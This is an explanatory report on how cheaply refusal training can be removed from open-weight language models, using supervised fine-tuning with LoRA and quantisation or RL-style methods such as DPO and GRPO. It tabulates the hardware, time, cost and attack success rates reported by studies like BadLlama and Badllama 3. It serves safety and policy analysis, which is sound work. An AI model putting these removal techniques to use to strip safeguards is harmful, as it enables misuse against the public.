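# The cost of removing refusals from open-weight language models, and what it means for safeguards after release

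## How models learn to refuse, and what changes when the weights are released

An open-weight language model has trained parameters that anyone can download, run and alter. These parameters, or weights, are the billions of numbers a model learns in training, and they determine what text it produces. Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss are open-weight models. A closed-weight model stays on its developer's computers, and customers use it through a website or a programming interface.

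Developers of both kinds commonly use refusal training, which teaches their chat models to decline harmful requests, such as requests for help with a crime. Anyone who has the weights can change them so that the model stops declining, which is called refusal removal. This differs from a jailbreak, a prompt worded to get past the refusals of an unaltered model. A jailbreak has to work again in each conversation, while removal is permanent for the altered copy and any copies made from it.

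How much removing refusals matters depends partly on how capable open-weight models are. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the best of them trail the best closed models by only 6 to 12 months. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that China in particular has embraced open weights, and that researchers see this as closing its capability gap with the United States.

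### From raw text to refusals

Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer runs a very large body of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the models were trained on trillions of tokens, and that the larger one took 2.1 million hours on NVIDIA H100 chips, equivalent to about 240 years on a single chip. Most of a model's knowledge, including dangerous knowledge, comes from this stage. The pretrained model does little besides continue text. Given a question, it may answer or it may produce more questions, as an exam paper would, and it has no particular tendency to refuse.

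The next stage, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model further to imitate example answers. Much later work builds on the training sequence set out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team hired about 40 contractors to write good answers, and fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of the time, on roughly 13,000 prompts.

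Imitation only goes so far, since people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write the ideal one. So the contractors also ranked answers, between four and nine per prompt, and the team trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. A reward model reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number r. The difference between two such numbers fixes the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

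P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being preferred, and an answer that leads by 2 points has about an 88 per cent chance. In the last stage, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the weights towards answers that score well. A penalty for straying too far from the supervised model keeps the language model from drifting into nonsense that scores well. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. "RLHF-style training" now covers any training that rewards preferred answers over others, whether people, a classifier or another model judges them. It includes newer preference-based and group-based algorithms that drop some of the components.

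This training doesn't necessarily produce refusals. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first during training, and they reported that their models mostly followed instructions even where that could lead to harm. They noted that the same technique could teach a model to refuse, but left that for later work. Whether a model learns to comply or refuse depends on which behavior is rewarded.

A model can learn to refuse through training that scores a refusal above the reply the user asked for. Suppose a user asks for a forged doctor's note to get out of a day's work, and the developer's policy rules out forgery. The model drafts two replies, one a short apology that says it cannot help and the other the note itself. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe a simplified scale for such cases. A brief, polite refusal scores 7, a refusal that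 scolds the user loses a point, and a reply with the forbidden content scores 1. After many such comparisons, the model becomes more likely to apologize than to comply, both for this request and for others like it. In their system, another language model answers narrow yes-or-no questions about each reply, such as whether it contains an apology or is judgemental. A formula turns the answers into a reward, which they add to an ordinary score for helpfulness.

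Rewarding refusals too freely produces a model that also declines harmless requests. Mu and colleagues therefore distinguished hard refusals from soft ones, such as an empathetic reply to someone who mentions self-harm, and included requests that the model should simply fulfil. Meta similarly trained *Llama 2* (2023) on demonstrations of safe answers, then used RLHF with a reward model devoted to safety. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes adding "borderline" prompts, which resemble harmful ones but deserve a helpful answer.

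Developers have recently begun to replace yes-or-no refusals with more graded responses. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method OpenAI used for GPT-5. It scores each reply for helpfulness h and safety s, both between 0 and 1, and uses the product h · s as the reward. A seriously unsafe reply therefore gets no reward, however helpful it is, and a safe but useless one gets little. A model trained this way answers a question about how car thieves work with a broad overview of well-known methods instead of a refusal. This behavior is subtler than a plain refusal, but the model still learns it through changes to its weights.

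Training a model how to behave takes much less computing than teaching it knowledge. Ouyang and colleagues reported that GPT-3's pretraining took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a million billion operations a second), while supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 and reinforcement learning took 60, under 2 per cent of the pretraining figure. That ratio is from 2022 and may not hold for today's reasoning models, which also go through reinforcement learning for mathematics and coding. Even so, someone removing refusals does not need to repeat the most compute-intensive training, because the downloaded weights already contain the model's knowledge.

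### Safeguards in the weights and safeguards around them

Refusal training is one of two safeguards built into the weights. The other is data filtering, in which the developer removes hazardous material from the text before pretraining so that the model never learns it. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, with a focus on biosecurity.

A company that runs a model as a service adds a second layer of safeguards around it. Filters screen what users type and what the model returns. Staff monitor for misuse, limit how fast an account can send requests, and close accounts that break the rules. These safeguards are separate from the model and depend on the company's own software, staff, and machines.

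A downloaded copy therefore arrives with its refusal training intact and with whatever gaps the data filtering left in its knowledge. It has no monitoring, rate limits or account bans, because there is no account. Filters are optional. Meta offers one, Llama Guard, as a separate system alongside its models, and a responsible business can install it. But Casper and colleagues call such external tools "trivial" for a holder of the weights to disable, and someone with bad intentions is unlikely to install one. Microsoft and NVIDIA made the same point in joint guidance for corporate users, saying that safeguards run by the provider "are no longer universally enforceable", as Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports. They advise whoever runs the model to supply filtering, access restrictions and human oversight, which is sensible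 advice for a bank but does not stop a person who wants the harmful answer.

The developer also loses the chance to correct mistakes once the weights are released. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and restored the earlier version after outside testers found the update excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which nobody can recall and which had over 3 million downloads a month when they wrote. When OpenAI released the gpt-oss models, it acknowledged that determined attackers could fine-tune them to bypass their refusals, and that it would have no way to add protections or revoke access.

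Filtering training data is an attractive safeguard because fine-tuning a model to be willing does not teach it facts it never learned, but the evidence on whether filtering is enough by itself is mixed. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which filtering sharply reduced what models knew about biological risks, and another that found one form of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. On their reading, filtering works best when it removes a whole scientific domain, and has much less effect on simple tendencies such as toxicity or the readiness to refuse. Requests for a fraudulent letter or a harassing message draw on ordinary knowledge, so there is no domain to remove, and refusal training is the only barrier in the weights.

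Volkov (2024), in *Badllama 3*, observed that most open-weight models of the time had received no safety fine-tuning. Refusal removal concerns the models that did receive it, which tend to be the more capable ones.

### What it takes to hold a model and alter it

Language models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many multiplications at once. To run at a useful speed, a model's weights have to fit in the GPU's memory, so memory is the first limit on who can work with which model. A consumer GPU, the kind sold for home computers, usually has 8 to 32 gigabytes (GB). A data-centre GPU such as the H100 typically has 80 GB or more and costs far more, but cloud companies rent them out by the hour.

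The memory that the weights occupy, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits per weight, divided by eight. Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits each. Quantisation rounds the weights so that each takes fewer bits to store, which shrinks the model in proportion, usually with some loss of quality.

| Model size | Memory at 16 bits per weight | Memory at 4 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
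| 8 billion parameters | 16 GB | 4 GB |
| 70 billion parameters | 140 GB | 35 GB |

At 4 bits, the smaller model fits on almost any gaming card. The larger one needs two 80 GB data-centre GPUs at 16 bits. At 4 bits it needs only one, but it is still slightly too large for the biggest consumer cards. These are minimums, because a running model also needs memory for the conversation it is processing. Some developers now compress their models before release. OpenAI released gpt-oss with most weights at 4.25 bits, so the 117-billion-parameter version fits on one 80 GB GPU and the 21-billion version runs on a system with 16 GB of memory.

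Training a model takes much more memory than running it, because the computer must also store, for each weight it trains, which way to adjust it and by how much. Volkov cites a figure of more than 780 GB for conventional training of a 65-billion-parameter model, about six times what the weights alone occupy at 16 bits. If that were the only way to fine-tune, only organisations with a rack of data-centre hardware could remove refusals from large models.

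Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the main reason fine-tuning a large model isn't expensive. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) explains the idea. A model consists largely of matrices, which are big tables of weights. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every entry of a table W. LoRA freezes W and trains only two thin tables, B and A, whose product is added to W, so an input x yields Wx + BAx. For example, a table of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns has a million entries. Thin tables of 1,000 by 10 and 10 by 1,000 have 20,000 between them, or 2 per cent, and in large models the share is often far smaller. The method works if the desired change is simple enough for the thin tables to express, which tends to be true of a change of manner, as opposed to a new body of knowledge.

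LoRA combines well with quantisation because it leaves the model's original weights unchanged, so they can be kept in memory at low precision. Lermen and colleagues put the memory requirement for a 70-billion-parameter model at 70 to 80 GB with 8-bit weights and at least 35 GB with 4-bit weights, depending on the training set-up. The finished add-on is a small file that other people can download and attach to their own copy of the model, so one person's training run can serve everyone who has the same model. Neither technique was developed for misuse, and hobbyists and companies use both every day to adapt models to their own documents or house style, which is a large part of why people want open weights.

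### Counting answers

Researchers usually use the attack success rate to measure whether a model's refusals have been removed. They give the model a fixed set of harmful requests, and a judge, normally an automatic classifier, marks each reply 1 if the model did what the request asked and 0 if it did not. The attack success rate is the average of these marks, so a model that complies with 90 of 100 requests scores 90 per cent. Some studies instead report the refusal rate, which would be 10 per cent in this example.

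The rate measures how often a model attempts an answer, not how good the answer is. Volkov warns that a model with a high score may therefore be producing gibberish. Confident but wrong instructions score the same as correct ones. The rate also does not show whether an answer gives the user anything that a search engine would not.

Comparisons between studies are even less reliable. Volkov counted 11 different versions of the measure in the literature, eight of which used test requests that the researchers had put together themselves. Some versions relied on human readers to judge the replies, others on language models, and two on simple text matching. Lermen and colleagues, for example, searched replies for stock refusal phrases, and on one of their two test sets also had a person read the altered model's replies. Phrase matching is crude, and it may become less accurate as developers adopt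 the graded approach of Yuan and colleagues, because it could count a cautious overview with no apology as compliance. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many conclusions drawn from attack success rates rest on "apples-to-oranges comparisons" or on measurements of low validity.

The attack success rate is most useful for comparing the same model before and after a change within one study. In tests by Lermen and colleagues, the unaltered Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters refused 744 of 783 harmful requests, an attack success rate of about 5 per cent. If that rate rises to 95 per cent after a change, the refusals are gone, even if the judge is flawed. But a difference between 90 per cent in one paper and 95 per cent in another means very little.

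Refusal training is a safeguard that remains in every downloaded copy of a model, and for many kinds of request it is the only one that does. Lermen and colleagues altered models to remove refusals using one GPU and a budget under $200. How much hardware, time, money, data and skill does removal take, and how useful is the safeguard if it is that easy to remove?

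## What removal by supervised fine-tuning has cost

The published prices for removing refusals by supervised fine-tuning range from nothing to about $200. Most include GPU rental for the final training run, and some also include the training data. None includes the researchers' time, which came to weeks or months in at least two cases.

### What a price includes

Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023), in *BadLlama*, assumed a rent of $1.50 per GPU-hour when they removed the refusals from the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. At that rate, $200 buys 133 hours. Consumer cards now rent for less. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports a total bill of $88.60 for 109 hours on RTX 4090s, a high-end gaming card, or about 81 cents an hour. That study compared ways of fine-tuning models to tell safe prompts from unsafe ones and did not remove any refusals, but the rent is the same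 whatever the training is for.

The memory needed for fine-tuning determines which GPUs a person has to rent. In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) adjusted every weight in their models instead of training a LoRA add-on. They used a machine with eight A100 data-centre GPUs of 80 GB each, but left out the largest Llama 2 model because they lacked the hardware. Lermen and colleagues fine-tuned that model the same year on a single GPU, using LoRA and quantisation to reduce the memory needed.

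Training data can cost far more than training. In *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) itemised the cost of repeating their work, which altered two closed models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Customers of the service upload example conversations and get access to an altered model, but not to its weights. The team estimated that their training set of 340 pairs of harmful requests and answers cost $180. About $135 of that was for writing the requests, at a student wage of $17 an hour, and the rest was for generating and checking the answers. Tuning GPT-3.5 on the finished set added $2.10.

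Even $180 is probably more than it would cost someone who reused public requests. The students wrote only 78 of the requests, in about an hour. The other 520 came from a public test set, but the team priced them as if students had written them too.

Volkov paid nothing for data, because he reused training sets from the two earlier Llama 2 projects, one with about 18,000 low-quality pairs and one with about 5,000 better ones. Neither set is public, so an outsider repeating his five-minute run would first need to assemble their own, though that need not be a large job. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, got most of the effect with 10 to 100 examples. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which describes software for measuring how dangerous an open-weight model becomes without its safeguards, uses a training set of 51 requests.

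The cost of skilled labour is harder to estimate. *unRLHF* (Gade, Ladish and Lermen, 2023) describes BadLlama as the result of a summer's work in a research training programme. Volkov began his study as a four-week project for a course on AI alignment. Four full-time weeks at the student wage that Zhan and colleagues used would cost about $2,700, more than ten times any of the published prices. An experienced engineer would cost several times as much as the student. But much of this labour went into finding out what works, and people who come later can read the results.

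Some of the labour goes into failed attempts. Gade and colleagues first tried to make a chat model behave like a raw pretrained model again, which cost about $50 for a model with 7 billion parameters. It worked badly, as the results depended heavily on the training settings and the altered model often repeated itself. The method that replaced it cost about $160. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* searches for good settings automatically, since small differences in them can determine whether a safeguard survives, and every setting it tries requires another training run. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* used 109 GPU-hours for ordinary fine-tuning work, and only 45 of them went to the main experiment's training runs. A removal project with the same overhead would use about 2.4 times the GPU-hours of its final run.

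Researchers also pay for testing that a misuser could skip. Gade and colleagues hired three contractors to judge three models' answers to 783 harmful requests, without telling them which model wrote each answer. Someone who only wants a compliant model could just try a few questions, though they would know much less about how often the model still refuses or whether it has become worse at other things.

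Only the first person to do the work pays these costs. Volkov's finished add-ons take up less than 100 megabytes, so everyone else with the same model needs only a short download.

### What the studies of 2023 and 2024 measured

The table gives the main results. "Answered" is each study's attack success rate and "refused" is its refusal rate. The studies used different test requests and judges, so the rows cannot be ranked.

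| Study | Model | Hardware | Time | Money | Harmful requests, before and after | Ability kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo (closed) | OpenAI's servers | – | under $0.20 | 1.8% → 88.8% answered | – |
| Qi and colleagues, 2023 | Llama 2, 7 billion | – | five weight updates | – | 0.3% → 50% answered | – |
| Yang and colleagues, 2023 | eight models, 7 to 13 billion | machine with eight A100s | within 1 GPU-hour | – | up to 98.5% (7 billion) and 99.5% (13 billion) answered, for Llama 2 | helpfulness kept, by their account |
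| Gade and colleagues, 2023 | Llama 2, 13 billion | rented cloud GPUs | tens of GPU-hours | under $200 | 99% → 2% refused | slightly lower on most of eight tests |
| Lermen and colleagues, 2023 | Llama 2, 70 billion | one GPU | – | under $200, data included | 95% → 0.6% refused | general knowledge 62% → 63% |
| Zhan and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-4 (closed) | OpenAI's servers | – | under $245, data included | 6.8% → 94.9% answered | general knowledge 82% → 81% |
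| Volkov, 2024 | Llama 3, 8 billion | one A100 | 5 minutes | under $0.50 | 0–23% → 86–97% answered, by category | general knowledge 58% → 57%, mathematics 76% → 68% |
| Volkov, 2024 | Llama 3, 70 billion | one A100 | 45 minutes | under $2.50 | 6–40% → 91–100% answered, by category | general knowledge 72% → 74%, mathematics 92% → 87% |
| Volkov, 2024 | Llama 3, 8 billion | one T4, free of charge | 30 minutes | $0 | – | – |

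Qi and colleagues' result for Llama 2 looks weaker than the others, partly because their standard was stricter. They wrote 330 requests covering 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, had GPT-4 score each reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and counted only those that scored 5. Half of the altered model's replies scored 5 after training on 10 examples, and 80 per cent did after either 50 or 100. The other 20 per cent may include evasive or poor answers as well as refusals.

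The same team found that the examples don't have to be harmful. They wrote ten conversations with no objectionable content, meant to make the model put obedience first. Training on these raised the share of harmful answers from 0 to 87 per cent in GPT-3.5 and from 0 to 72 per cent in Llama 2. Training on standard public collections of harmless instructions also weakened the refusals. The share of harmful answers rose from below 1 per cent to between 12 and 19 per cent in Llama 2, depending on the collection, and from about 5 per cent to between 24 and 32 per cent in GPT-3.5. So a company that fine-tunes a model for its own customers may remove part of the safeguard by accident.

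Removing refusals takes little data partly because the training generalises, so the examples need not cover everything someone might later ask. Yang and colleagues tested their altered models on 200 requests about illegal activity, hate speech and malware, three subjects they had kept out of the training data. The figures in the table, which Gade and colleagues cite, are for these subjects. The training examples were single questions in English, yet the altered models also complied in longer conversations and in other languages, including French and Chinese. Lermen and colleagues saw something similar with requests to reproduce copyrighted text, which their training set did not cover. Counting those requests, their 70-billion-parameter model refused 1.9 per cent of the requests it was given.

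Gade et al. and Lermen et al. each spent under $200, although Lermen et al.'s largest model had five times as many parameters. Gade et al. trained without LoRA or any similar efficiency technique. Their model refused 2.11 per cent of a public set of 520 harmful instructions on the first try, and none when given three tries at each. This count relied on matching stock refusal phrases, and the set is repetitive, with 24 variations on building a bomb. Human judgements of the model's responses to 783 requests, which the team wrote for the purpose, are better evidence. The judges found that the model followed about 99.5 per cent of requests in most categories and 90 per cent of requests for hate speech. A single evaluator rated its answers, on average, between moderately and very helpful.

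Gade and colleagues calculated that pretraining the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 took Meta 368,640 GPU-hours. At their rate of $1.50 per GPU-hour, that comes to about $553,000, more than 2,700 times what Gade and colleagues spent removing the model's refusals. Meta also hired over 350 people for one stage of the safety training.

Zhan and colleagues' results come from a small test of 59 requests. The original GPT-4 answered four of them, and the altered version answered 56. On 16 harder requests, some about weapons, the altered model complied with ten when asked directly and with the other six after further conversation. The $245 includes $63.18 for tuning GPT-4, a service OpenAI did not yet sell to the public. That figure is a guess, made by multiplying the price for GPT-3.5 by 30.

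Zhan and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI, which began filtering some harmful requests out of uploaded training data. The team's own examples still passed the filter when they wrote their paper. OpenAI could keep tightening it, an option a developer loses once it releases a model's weights.

### From hours to minutes

Volkov's *Badllama 3* is the usual source for the claim that refusals can be removed in minutes. The standard runs, with LoRA and 4-bit weights on one A100, took 5 minutes for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 45 minutes for the 70-billion-parameter one. Volkov then tried two newer methods, one that trains an even smaller add-on than LoRA and one that edits the model without training it. He reports that these cut the time to 1 minute for the smaller model and 30 minutes for the larger. He describes this as a three- to fivefold reduction, which fits the smaller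 model but not the larger, where the time fell by only a third.

The newer methods also removed refusals less thoroughly on the larger model. On HarmBench, a public set of harmful test requests, the standard run raised compliance to between 91 and 100 per cent in every category except copyright. The smaller add-on reached 77 per cent for general harm and 78 per cent for misinformation. The standard run takes 15 minutes longer, so anyone who has that time has little reason to prefer the add-on.

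The free run took 30 minutes with the smaller model on a T4, an older data-centre card that Google lends out through an online service. It cost $0 only because Google lent the card for free and the training data was already available.

Volkov also writes that removal took hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. Only the 2024 figure comes from his own runs. The 2023 figure comes from private communication about the BadLlama project. The 2022 figure is an estimate based on another team's run, which took 24 GPU-hours to teach a 7-billion-parameter model to follow instructions and did not remove any refusals. Volkov scaled this up in proportion to model size, to 65 billion parameters, which gives a little over 200 GPU-hours. The project and the model behind this estimate both date from 2023.

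The three figures also refer to models of different sizes. Volkov compares models with about the same score on a general-knowledge test, and by 2024 a model with 8 billion parameters could match the older one with 65 billion. This comparison is reasonable for measuring the cost of getting a compliant model of a given ability, but much of the fall in cost comes from smaller models improving, and only part of it from faster training methods.

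The quality of the answers is less clear. Volkov says that they look reasonable "to the naked eye" and left a proper comparison with the original model for later. He tested general ability with shortened versions of standard exams, so a change of a few points could be noise. Mathematics scores fell by more than that, about 8 points for the smaller model and 5 for the larger, which suggests that very cheap removal may weaken the model's ability to reason.

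### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Volkov expected the cost to fall a further two- to tenfold during 2025. A more recent timing does not settle whether it did. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters on 2,500 harmful examples took 62 seconds on four H200 cards. That is about four GPU-minutes, close to Volkov's five, though on a newer and faster chip. Even at $10 per GPU-hour, a deliberately high guess, the run would cost about 70 cents. The run was meant to produce a bad example for a defence to steer away from, so it is evidence of how long fine-tuning takes, but not of how many refusals remained.

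Removing refusals by supervised fine-tuning may also make a model less capable. *Token Buncher* (2025), which proposes a defence against removal by reinforcement learning, argues that reinforcement learning removes refusals more effectively than supervised fine-tuning and does less damage to general performance.

Developers rarely publish their safety training sets, so it is hard to compare the number of examples used to train refusals with the number needed to remove them. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) therefore did the safety training themselves in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*. They trained the raw 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to follow instructions, and included about 7,700 examples of safe replies to harmful requests. The resulting model gave harmful replies to 3.3 per cent of test requests. Further training on 100 harmful examples raised this to 64 per cent.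 Training instead on 100 harmless examples, chosen to have the same effect, raised it to 70 per cent.

More safety training helped only a little. Hsiung and colleagues trained one version of their model on 1,000 safety examples and another on 7,700, then fine-tuned both on the same 100 harmful examples. About 76 per cent of the first version's replies were then harmful, roughly 12 percentage points more than the second's. Their model was their own imitation of Meta's, and a developer with better data might do better, but the result gives little reason to hope that more safety data alone would make removal expensive.

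*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested an attack that substantially weakened the refusals of small chat models by fine-tuning them on ten harmless question-and-answer pairs, on subjects such as building a birdhouse. The survey presents this mainly as a problem for companies that sell fine-tuning, because a filter for harmful training data would not catch it. Someone using the attack on an open-weight model would also not need to write or collect harmful material, which was the largest expense that Zhan and colleagues listed. However, the finding covers only small models, and the attack weakened their refusals rather than removing them completely.

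### How small the training is

A rough calculation shows why the GPU bill is so low. Training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations for every parameter and every token. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, produce the model's prediction, and about four more go into working out how to adjust the weights:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Suppose a person fine-tunes a model with 8 billion parameters on 2 million tokens, and the developer had pretrained it on 15 trillion, roughly the scale of Llama 3:

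Fine-tuning: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10⁶) ≈ 1 × 10¹⁷ operations

Pretraining: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 7 × 10²³ operations

The removal run takes about one part in 7.5 million of the computation used for pretraining. Model size cancels out, so the fraction would be the same for any model pretrained on that much text.

The 2 million tokens are an assumption, based on a single pass through 5,000 examples of 400 tokens each. Volkov's better training set had 5,000 examples. The length is generous, since the examples of Zhan and colleagues averaged about 258 tokens. More passes would increase the computation in proportion, and LoRA would reduce it, because the frozen weights don't need to be adjusted. None of these changes would shift the estimate by much more than a factor of ten.

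The result also roughly agrees with the measured times. An A100 has a theoretical peak of about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At 40 per cent of that, a realistic rate for training, the fine-tuning run would take about 13 minutes. Volkov's took 5 minutes, and LoRA and shorter examples could account for most of the difference.

The fraction covers one successful run and leaves out all other costs, including data and failed attempts. That is partly why it is so much smaller than the ratio of one to 2,700 implied by BadLlama's costs. Comparing removal with pretraining also makes removal look especially cheap, because pretraining isn't what installs the refusals. The gap is much narrower when removal is compared with safety training alone. Hsiung and colleagues needed 100 examples to undo most of the effect of about 7,700 safety-training examples.

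### Home computers and rented ones

Yang and colleagues used A100s and Volkov used A100s and a T4, all of them data-centre cards. The largest model that Lermen and colleagues altered needed more memory than any consumer GPU has. Accounts of this research often say that anyone with a gaming computer can remove a model's refusals, which is probably true of small models but extrapolates from most of the measurements above.

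The T4 has 16 GB of memory, as many gaming cards do, and is slower than most recent ones. If it can remove refusals from a model with 8 billion parameters in half an hour, a home computer with a 16 GB card should take about the same time or less. Researchers now treat such hardware as adequate for ordinary work. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, each fine-tuning run used a single RTX 4090, and the team did its early trials on a laptop. But those runs trained classifiers, so their duration is not direct evidence of how long it takes to remove refusals.

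The extrapolation does not hold for a model with 70 billion parameters, which does not fit on any single consumer card even at 4 bits per weight. Someone could split the model across two cards or move part of it into the computer's ordinary memory, which would be slower and less convenient, but these studies include no timings for such a set-up. There is little reason to try it, since Volkov's run on a rented A100 cost less than $2.50.

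## RLHF-style training used against refusals

Unlike supervised fine-tuning, most RLHF-style training doesn't need example answers for the model to copy, because the model writes its own answers and a judge scores them. Researchers have removed refusals this way with 64 harmful requests and no example answers, and later with a single request. In the one study that timed both methods on the same hardware, RLHF-style training took up to a third more GPU time than supervised fine-tuning and usually did less damage to the model's other abilities.

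### A reward and a penalty for drifting

The usual objective in this kind of training has two parts. For a prompt and an answer y, the algorithm tries to make the average of this quantity as large as possible:

r(y) − β · log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

The first part, r(y), is the reward. In the second part, π(y) is the probability that the model in training writes the answer y, and π₀(y) is the probability that the original model would have written it. If the two probabilities are equal, their ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0 and there is no penalty. The average of that logarithm over many answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The number β sets how large the penalty is for a given difference.

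The best model under this objective gives each answer y a probability proportional to π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β). Suppose a developer starts with a model that complies with some harmful request 95 times in 100 and refuses five times, and sets the reward at 1 for refusing and 0 for complying. With β at 1, the best model refuses 12.5 per cent of the time, because the penalty keeps it close to the starting model. With β at 0.1, it refuses 99.9 per cent of the time. If the developer instead starts with a model that refuses 95 times in 100 and rewards it for complying, the same percentages apply to compliance, since nothing in the formula refers to safety or harm.

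The long-standing algorithm for this objective is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Feng, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain in *TokenBuncher* that once the judge has scored the answers, PPO estimates how much better or worse each one was than expected, then makes the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely. PPO limits how much each update can change the model. It gets the expected score from a value network, which is another model as large as the one in training. A full run can therefore involve four models: the one in training, a frozen copy of the original, the reward model and the value network.

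RLHF-style training is cumbersome enough that some researchers avoid it even when they want to add refusals. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) used supervised fine-tuning for its safety training because it was simpler and cheaper and needed no reward model. Two newer algorithms make preference-based training less cumbersome.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, has no reward model. It relies on the same algebra run backwards. If the best model's probabilities follow from the rewards, then the rewards can be read off from the probabilities: r(y) equals β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)), plus a term that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. A preference depends only on the difference between two rewards, so the extra term cancels. Putting the rest into the preference formula for reward models gives:

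P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β · log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − β · log(π(B)/π₀(B))))

Training raises P for each pair in the data, where A is the answer marked as better. Both ratios start at 1, so P starts at one half. If training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, P rises to two thirds when β is 0.5.

*Addition by Subtraction* (2026) explains that in refusal training, A can be a refusal and B a reply with the harmful content. The model also doesn't have to generate answers during training, because both are already in the data. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) attributes DPO's rapid adoption, including in Llama 3, to these two advantages. Someone removing refusals can swap the labels on the same pairs, but they would need harmful answers, as in supervised fine-tuning.

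DPO's training objective depends only on the gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, so both probabilities can fall while the gap widens. The lost probability goes to other answers, which may be harmful even if no one intended that. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) gives examples of unsafe prompts for which models first produced two refusals, then complied after DPO training on those prompts.

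### Group relative policy optimisation

Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, keeps the judge and drops the value network. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it for training on mathematics. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each score with the rest of the group:

advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group

If four answers score 0, 0, 0 and 1, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The last answer has an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58 each, so training makes the last one more likely and the others less likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, reports that dropping the value network cuts the run's memory use by close to half.

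GRPO learns only from score differences between answers in the same group. If all four answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Feng and colleagues propose a defence that exploits this.

GRPO can teach a model to refuse harmful requests, which is its ordinary use in safety training. *HarDBench* (2026), a study of chatbots that help people finish harmful drafts, gave a model the same reward for refusing a harmful request as for answering a harmless one. It judged responses by checking for typical refusal phrases, which shows that even a crude reward can work for training.

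*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) describes reinforcement learning on o3-mini with opposite graders. Some rewarded insecure code or inaccurate advice, and others rewarded good code or advice. The models learned to satisfy both kinds of grader. Those trained with good graders learned quickly and never showed misaligned behavior. These experiments weren't about refusals, but they confirm in practice what the formulas suggest.

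### Reinforcement learning compared with supervised fine-tuning

In 2024, Rosati and colleagues trained models to stop refusing by reversing the preferences, so that the unsafe answer counted as the better one. *HarmRLVR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the first exploration of harmful reinforcement learning. According to that paper, Rosati and colleagues showed that PPO and DPO could damage a model's safety even more than supervised fine-tuning, and that defences against supervised fine-tuning often failed to stop them.

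Feng and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in August 2025, compared the two approaches under matched conditions. They trained three chat models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on about 4,000 harmful requests, using the same two H200 data-centre GPUs for every run. The supervised runs trained the models to copy the harmful answers that came with the requests, while the GRPO runs used scores from a small classifier instead. Because supervised fine-tuning is sensitive to how strongly each example changes the weights, the team ran it at three strengths, and the table shows the weakest and strongest. Each cell gives the share of replies judged harmful on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 requests, followed by the score on a test of school mathematics.

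| Model | Original | Supervised, gentlest | Supervised, strongest | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 9% harmful, 81% maths | 33%, 75% | 65%, 40% | 73%, 79% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 6% harmful, 89% maths | 30%, 88% | 68%, 49% | 79%, 89% |
| Ministral, 8 billion | 20% harmful, 73% maths | 69%, 74% | 71%, 43% | 84%, 75% |

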